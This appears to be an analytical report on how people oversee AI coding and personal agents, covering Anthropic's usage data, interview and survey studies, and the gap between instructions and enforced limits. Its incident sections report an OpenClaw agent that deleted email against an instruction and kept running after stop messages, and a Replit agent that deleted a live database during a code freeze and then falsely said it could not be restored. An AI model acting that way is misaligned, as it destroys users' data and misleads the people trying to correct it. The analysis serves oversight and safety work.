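Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and automated review. It analyzed Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. An easily reversible change to a local file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

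Harm with a severity of 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions with automated review. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Automated review may have prevented some of that harm, but it didn't become the default until August, so people had chosen their own settings. Someone working on a live database might have kept manual approval because the work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse. But automated review allows longer sessions with more opportunities for harm, which would make its lower rate more impressive. The "manual" sessions may also include people whose broad standing rules let dangerous commands run without a prompt. The comparison would then be with manual approval as people actually set it up, not with someone checking every command.

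The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. In a hypothetical example, each design leads to 24 seriously harmful sessions per 100,000, and the systems flag all of them. If they flag 1,000 sessions under automated review but only 381 under manual approval, the harmful shares are 2.4% and 6.3%, even though the designs are equally safe. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of flagged sessions or the share of all sessions that were flagged.

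The grading may also favour automated review. When the automated reviewer missed overreach, it had often accepted weak evidence of consent. If the grading model does the same, it will record some unwanted harm as requested, and the comparison will exclude that harm.

Automated review is probably safer than typical manual approval, because the experiment with 1,053 testers also supports that conclusion and doesn't depend on who chose which setting. The flagged sessions add little to the estimate of how much safer it is. A better test would assign the settings at random and sample from all sessions. Comparing sessions just before and after the August change of default would also help, because many people changed settings then without choosing to.

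### One company's records, classified by its own model

Software can count approvals, interruptions and sessions in bypass mode directly, but a model has to judge the complexity of a task, the reason for an interruption, whether a person was present and the severity of harm. Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications against internal data and found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. It couldn't read most of the records to look for other errors.

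When Claude classifies Claude's work, the same mistake can affect both the work and the classification. If Claude doesn't detect that a task has failed, it may later classify the session as a success. Independent graders, human or automated, could check a sample of sessions from users who agree to it.

Claude Code's records also mostly concern software, which people can test before they use it. Nearly half of the API tool calls were for software engineering. A shopper who relies on Muse can't test whether it chose the right present, so there is little reason to expect the same pattern of interruptions as among Claude Code users.

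A company also chooses which questions to study with its data. Anthropic concedes that the analyses AI companies publish often address the companies' questions rather than those of outside researchers. In spring 2026, it let three outside institutions design and run studies of Claude's usage. According to Anthropic's terms for the pilot, the researchers received only aggregated results, not conversations. The company could review their work for privacy, potential misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other say in what they published. This made the choice of questions more independent, although the researchers still relied on Anthropic's system for the results.

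### Do people give agents too little autonomy?

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. The increase was steady across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that existing models could already have worked alone for longer.

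Steady growth could also come from improvements to the product or from people attempting bigger tasks. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users grew. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, but a turn also ends when Claude finishes, so many short turns may be small requests.

Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. This is a weak comparison with the 45 minutes that Claude worked, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because the five hours are a person's working time. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

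Whether a model can handle a task also depends on what happens if it fails. A 50% success rate may be good enough for a draft that someone will check, but in the earlier worked example, acting at a probability of 50% without asking would lose 15 points on average.

The better evidence comes from Anthropic's own staff, who intervened less while Claude succeeded more often on their hardest tasks. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and both Claude and the product improved during those months. If people intervened less because Claude made fewer mistakes, their trust was keeping up with its ability. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make similar arguments about unused ability, and all three companies profit when people hand more work to agents.

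The claim is probably right about many harmless actions, since people spend time approving commands that were unlikely to do damage. It is much less convincing when people have switched off every check on an agent with access to a live database. The same person can make both mistakes, first answering dozens of needless prompts and then turning them all off. Average turn lengths can't show this. Researchers could test the claim directly by randomly giving people looser or tighter limits on one kind of action at a time, then comparing the work they finished and the damage they had to repair.

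## Interviews, surveys and incident reports

Usage records show that experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than newcomers do. The records don't show what these users look at before stepping in or what they decide to let pass, but interviewers can ask. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu of Microsoft interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. Most used agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft.

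### Four forms of oversight

| Form | Examples | How developers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Lists of forbidden actions, a file of project instructions | All saw the need, but some just kept the default settings |
| Joint planning | Drafting a plan with the agent, splitting up the task | Often, partly to save time on later review |
| Watching in real time | Reading the agent's reasoning, pausing it | Rarely |
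| Later review | Reading the changed code, running tests | The form they discussed most |

Joint planning took real effort. One developer learned not to "go hands-off" after an agent made a technical decision in one part of a project and a conflicting one hours later. Developers split work into pieces that were easy to test, and one sometimes wrote the crucial lines of code to show the agent what to do.

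That preparation helps explain why they seldom watched the agent work. On production software, they usually gave it small tasks that took about a minute or less, so there was little to watch. Correcting the agent midway also worked badly, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. These habits may not suit longer tasks, which give an agent more time to build on a mistake.

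Developers reviewed the code more thoroughly later on when more was at stake. One approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would make decisions that depended on knowing how the code behaved. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else at the same time.

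The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four categories partly reflect those questions. Seventeen interviews also can't show how common each habit is among developers in general.

### Shortcuts in review

Agents produce more code than people can comfortably read, and several developers relied on passing tests instead of reading it. One argued that if the tests were certain to capture what the designers wanted, developers could treat the code as "a complete black box".

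That condition is hard to meet, particularly when the agent also writes the tests. An agent that misunderstands a request can build the same mistake into both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass. Tests can also miss work the agent left out, as they did when one of Waypoint's comparison plans was only partly completed. They seldom reveal changes that nobody requested, because nobody thought to test for them.

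Some developers relied on plans as proof of the work and also skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent when they knew little about the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that "they looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and was more confident when the answers agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but less useful if both learned from the same outdated documentation.

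Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair for people with too much to read, but the study didn't test how many errors each shortcut lets through. Checking a plan and checking a good set of tests may both save an hour, but one could be far riskier than the other.

### How much control professionals keep

Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 professionals work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. The title refers to *vibe coding*, in which people trust an agent's code instead of reviewing it carefully.

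All 13 participants controlled the software's design, its implementation or both, and nine reviewed every change. Two had plans of 70 or more steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Eight said that agents might do more than they were asked to, such as creating extra files or installing unneeded packages. In the survey, respondents reported changing the agent's code about half the time on average, and none considered agents suitable for completely autonomous work.

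But three of the 13 developers, who were working on unfamiliar tasks, didn't necessarily read the code. Instead, they monitored the agent's decisions and checked what the program did. "Control" in this study therefore ranges from reading every line to checking whether the program works, and developers used looser control where they had less expertise. That fits the trust in unfamiliar territory that Dhanorkar and colleagues describe.

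The two studies also differ in method. People probably work more carefully than usual when a researcher watches them for 45 minutes, whereas in an interview they can admit what they skip. Huang and colleagues recruited survey participants through public AI projects on GitHub, and only 6% of the people they contacted responded. The respondents were probably keener on agents than most developers, which makes their reluctance to allow full autonomy more striking.

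Claude Code's records show that very experienced users often turn off permission prompts. This may not contradict the interviews, because a developer can turn off the prompts and still read every change before releasing it. Neither the interviews nor the records show how many developers do this.

### The Human Agency Scale

Developers are a small and unusually technical group. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs, and asked 52 AI experts to rate the same tasks. Both groups used the Human Agency Scale, on which a higher number means more human involvement, the reverse of Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

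| Level | Role of the person and the AI |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI does the whole task alone |
| H2 | The AI needs a little human input to do its best |
| H3 | The person and the AI are equal partners and do better together than either alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. Workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%. On the remaining quarter, experts thought more human involvement was necessary than workers wanted.

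Experts rated 16 occupations as mainly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Workers mostly chose H5 only for editors, while experts mostly chose it only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. The ratings date from early 2025, and experts would probably rate several of these jobs lower on the scale now, especially mathematicians.

Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the involvement they desire, but the question asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". A worker who doubts that AI can do a task might answer H4 and still be glad to hand it over to a system that could. When asked separately to suppose that AI could do the whole task, workers on average favoured automating 46.1% of the tasks. So part of the gap between workers and experts may be a disagreement about what AI can do rather than about who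 should be in charge. Distrust of AI's accuracy or ability was also the most common worry among workers who expressed one.

Agreement among the experts on the scale was 0.51, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so a one-level difference between workers and experts on a single task means little.

### What people would let a personal agent do

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 American adults similar questions between April and July 2026, but about everyday life as well as work. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, such as booking travel, managing subscriptions and getting support when distressed.

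People wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. The rest were spread fairly evenly between "a little", "a moderate amount" and "a lot". Preferences depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Kind of task | AI should do all of it | AI should do none of it |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Personal finance | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 10.0% | 31.8% |

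After statistical adjustment for other differences, people who trusted the agent more still wanted it to do more, but the amount of collaboration they thought a task needed was almost unrelated to how much of it they wanted to automate. This partly supports Shneiderman's view that automation and human control are separate dimensions. For example, someone may want an agent to do nearly all the work of arranging an appointment but still insist on choosing the time.

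Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the final decision. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming one. The written answers support this conclusion only modestly. Explicit requests for a person to keep review, approval or the final choice appeared in 8.8% of usable answers from people who wanted at least some automation and described how the AI should do the task. Others may have taken approval for granted, since the question didn't ask about it. The sample also leaned towards AI, as everyone had used it before and 62% felt positive about it.

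Polls about shopping show how much the wording matters. Gartner (2026) asked 322 American consumers in January whether they would let AI make purchase decisions, and no more than 11% agreed for any type of product. In August, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported a survey by the marketing company Croud in which 69% would let AI buy something without their approval of the individual transaction. A person who wants the same dog food reordered every month could say no to the first question and yes to the second. Answers also differed by age in an Ipsos poll reported by Practical Ecommerce, in which 27% of Generation Z would let an agent choose and buy a product without approval, compared with 4% of Generation X.

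People are much stricter about decisions that institutions make about them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in which fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. These answers are weak evidence of how closely someone would want to supervise an agent that books their holidays.

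All these surveys record what people say they want, usually from a system they have only imagined. Someone who asks to approve every purchase may later approve the requests without reading them, as many people did in the trials of permission prompts.

### An agent that deleted its user's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, connected OpenClaw to her email. According to her posts, reproduced by Willison (2026), she asked the agent to suggest messages to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This approach had worked well on a small test inbox.

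Her real inbox was far bigger. When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, the software can replace the earlier parts with a summary, a process called *compaction*. In this case, the summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting email.

Yue tried to stop it from her phone. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She had to run to the computer that hosted it and end the program there.

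Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. Yue is the original source for both accounts, so more coverage doesn't make the details more certain. A note in one of the agent's commands mentioned moving old email to the trash, where people can usually recover it for a while, but it is unclear whether Yue recovered hers.

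Soon afterwards, the developers released a version that recognises more stop phrases. These include "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that", according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), so two of Yue's three orders should now work. The phrase must still be the whole message, so "Stop don't do anything" might not work. The change makes the agent easier to stop, but it doesn't prevent compaction from removing an instruction to ask first.

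IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. That promise offers no more protection than the original instruction, because both are only text in a conversation. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". But she had given a clear order and tried it out first on a small inbox, which couldn't reveal a failure that occurs only in long conversations.

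### A deleted production database

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. He had declared a *code freeze*, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, and had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025). The agent deleted the live production database anyway.

Lemkin's orders were only instructions to the model, and nothing outside it blocked the deletion. The agent was supposed to be doing development work but had access to the production database. According to NDTV, Lemkin said the deletion happened without warning, so a stop button would probably not have helped.

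The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried anyway and got it back, as he confirmed in a post quoted by LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent. Agents are therefore an unreliable source on whether an action can be undone, and people need a way to see and restore backups without going through the agent.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated this. A language model's explanation for a mistake can be plausible without being a reliable account of the cause. The agent's access to the live database explains much better how one bad command could do so much damage.

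Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund and an investigation. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had begun automatically separating development and production databases, had improved its system for restoring data, and was developing a planning-only mode. These changes address the causes better than OpenClaw's longer list of stop phrases, because separate databases keep development work away from live data and a planning-only mode lets people discuss changes without the agent being able to make them.

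### Instructions and enforced limits

Both users gave clear instructions, but an instruction in a conversation works only if the model still has the text, interprets it correctly and follows it. An *enforced limit* is part of the software or account permissions around the model, so it still applies when the model loses or misinterprets the instruction.

| What the person wants | As an instruction | As an enforced limit |
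|---|---|---|
| No email deleted without approval | "Don't action until I tell you to" | A connection that lets the agent read email but not delete it |
| No changes to live data | A code freeze announced in the chat | A login that works only on a separate development copy |
| A way to stop the agent | A message for the model to interpret | A button that ends the program running the agent |
| A way to undo its actions | The agent's advice about what can be restored | A backup that the agent can't alter |

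Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers who mostly tried to control agents through prompts, and many felt they had little control. A file of project instructions loaded in every session is less likely to disappear than a sentence in a long chat, but the model can still misinterpret or fail to follow it. A deny list gives stronger control if the surrounding software checks it before each action.

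Enforced limits can have gaps too. A rule that blocks the delete command doesn't stop an agent from replacing a file with an empty one. Restricting what the agent can reach is safer than listing every command that might cause harm. But an agent without permission to delete email can't finish clearing out an inbox, so the person has to do the last step or grant access.

Users still need instructions for wishes that are hard to turn into permissions, such as "archive the newsletters, but keep anything about my daughter's school". The agent may get some of these wrong, but if it is blocked from permanently deleting messages, the user can still find the wrongly archived ones.

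The two incidents show that a clear instruction can fail in real use, even if it worked in a test, but they don't show how often this happens. A safety researcher racing to stop her own agent makes the news, but people don't report it when an agent tidies an inbox as asked. Developers could estimate the failure rate by giving agents the same instruction in many long tasks, some with compaction, and counting how often the agents act without permission.
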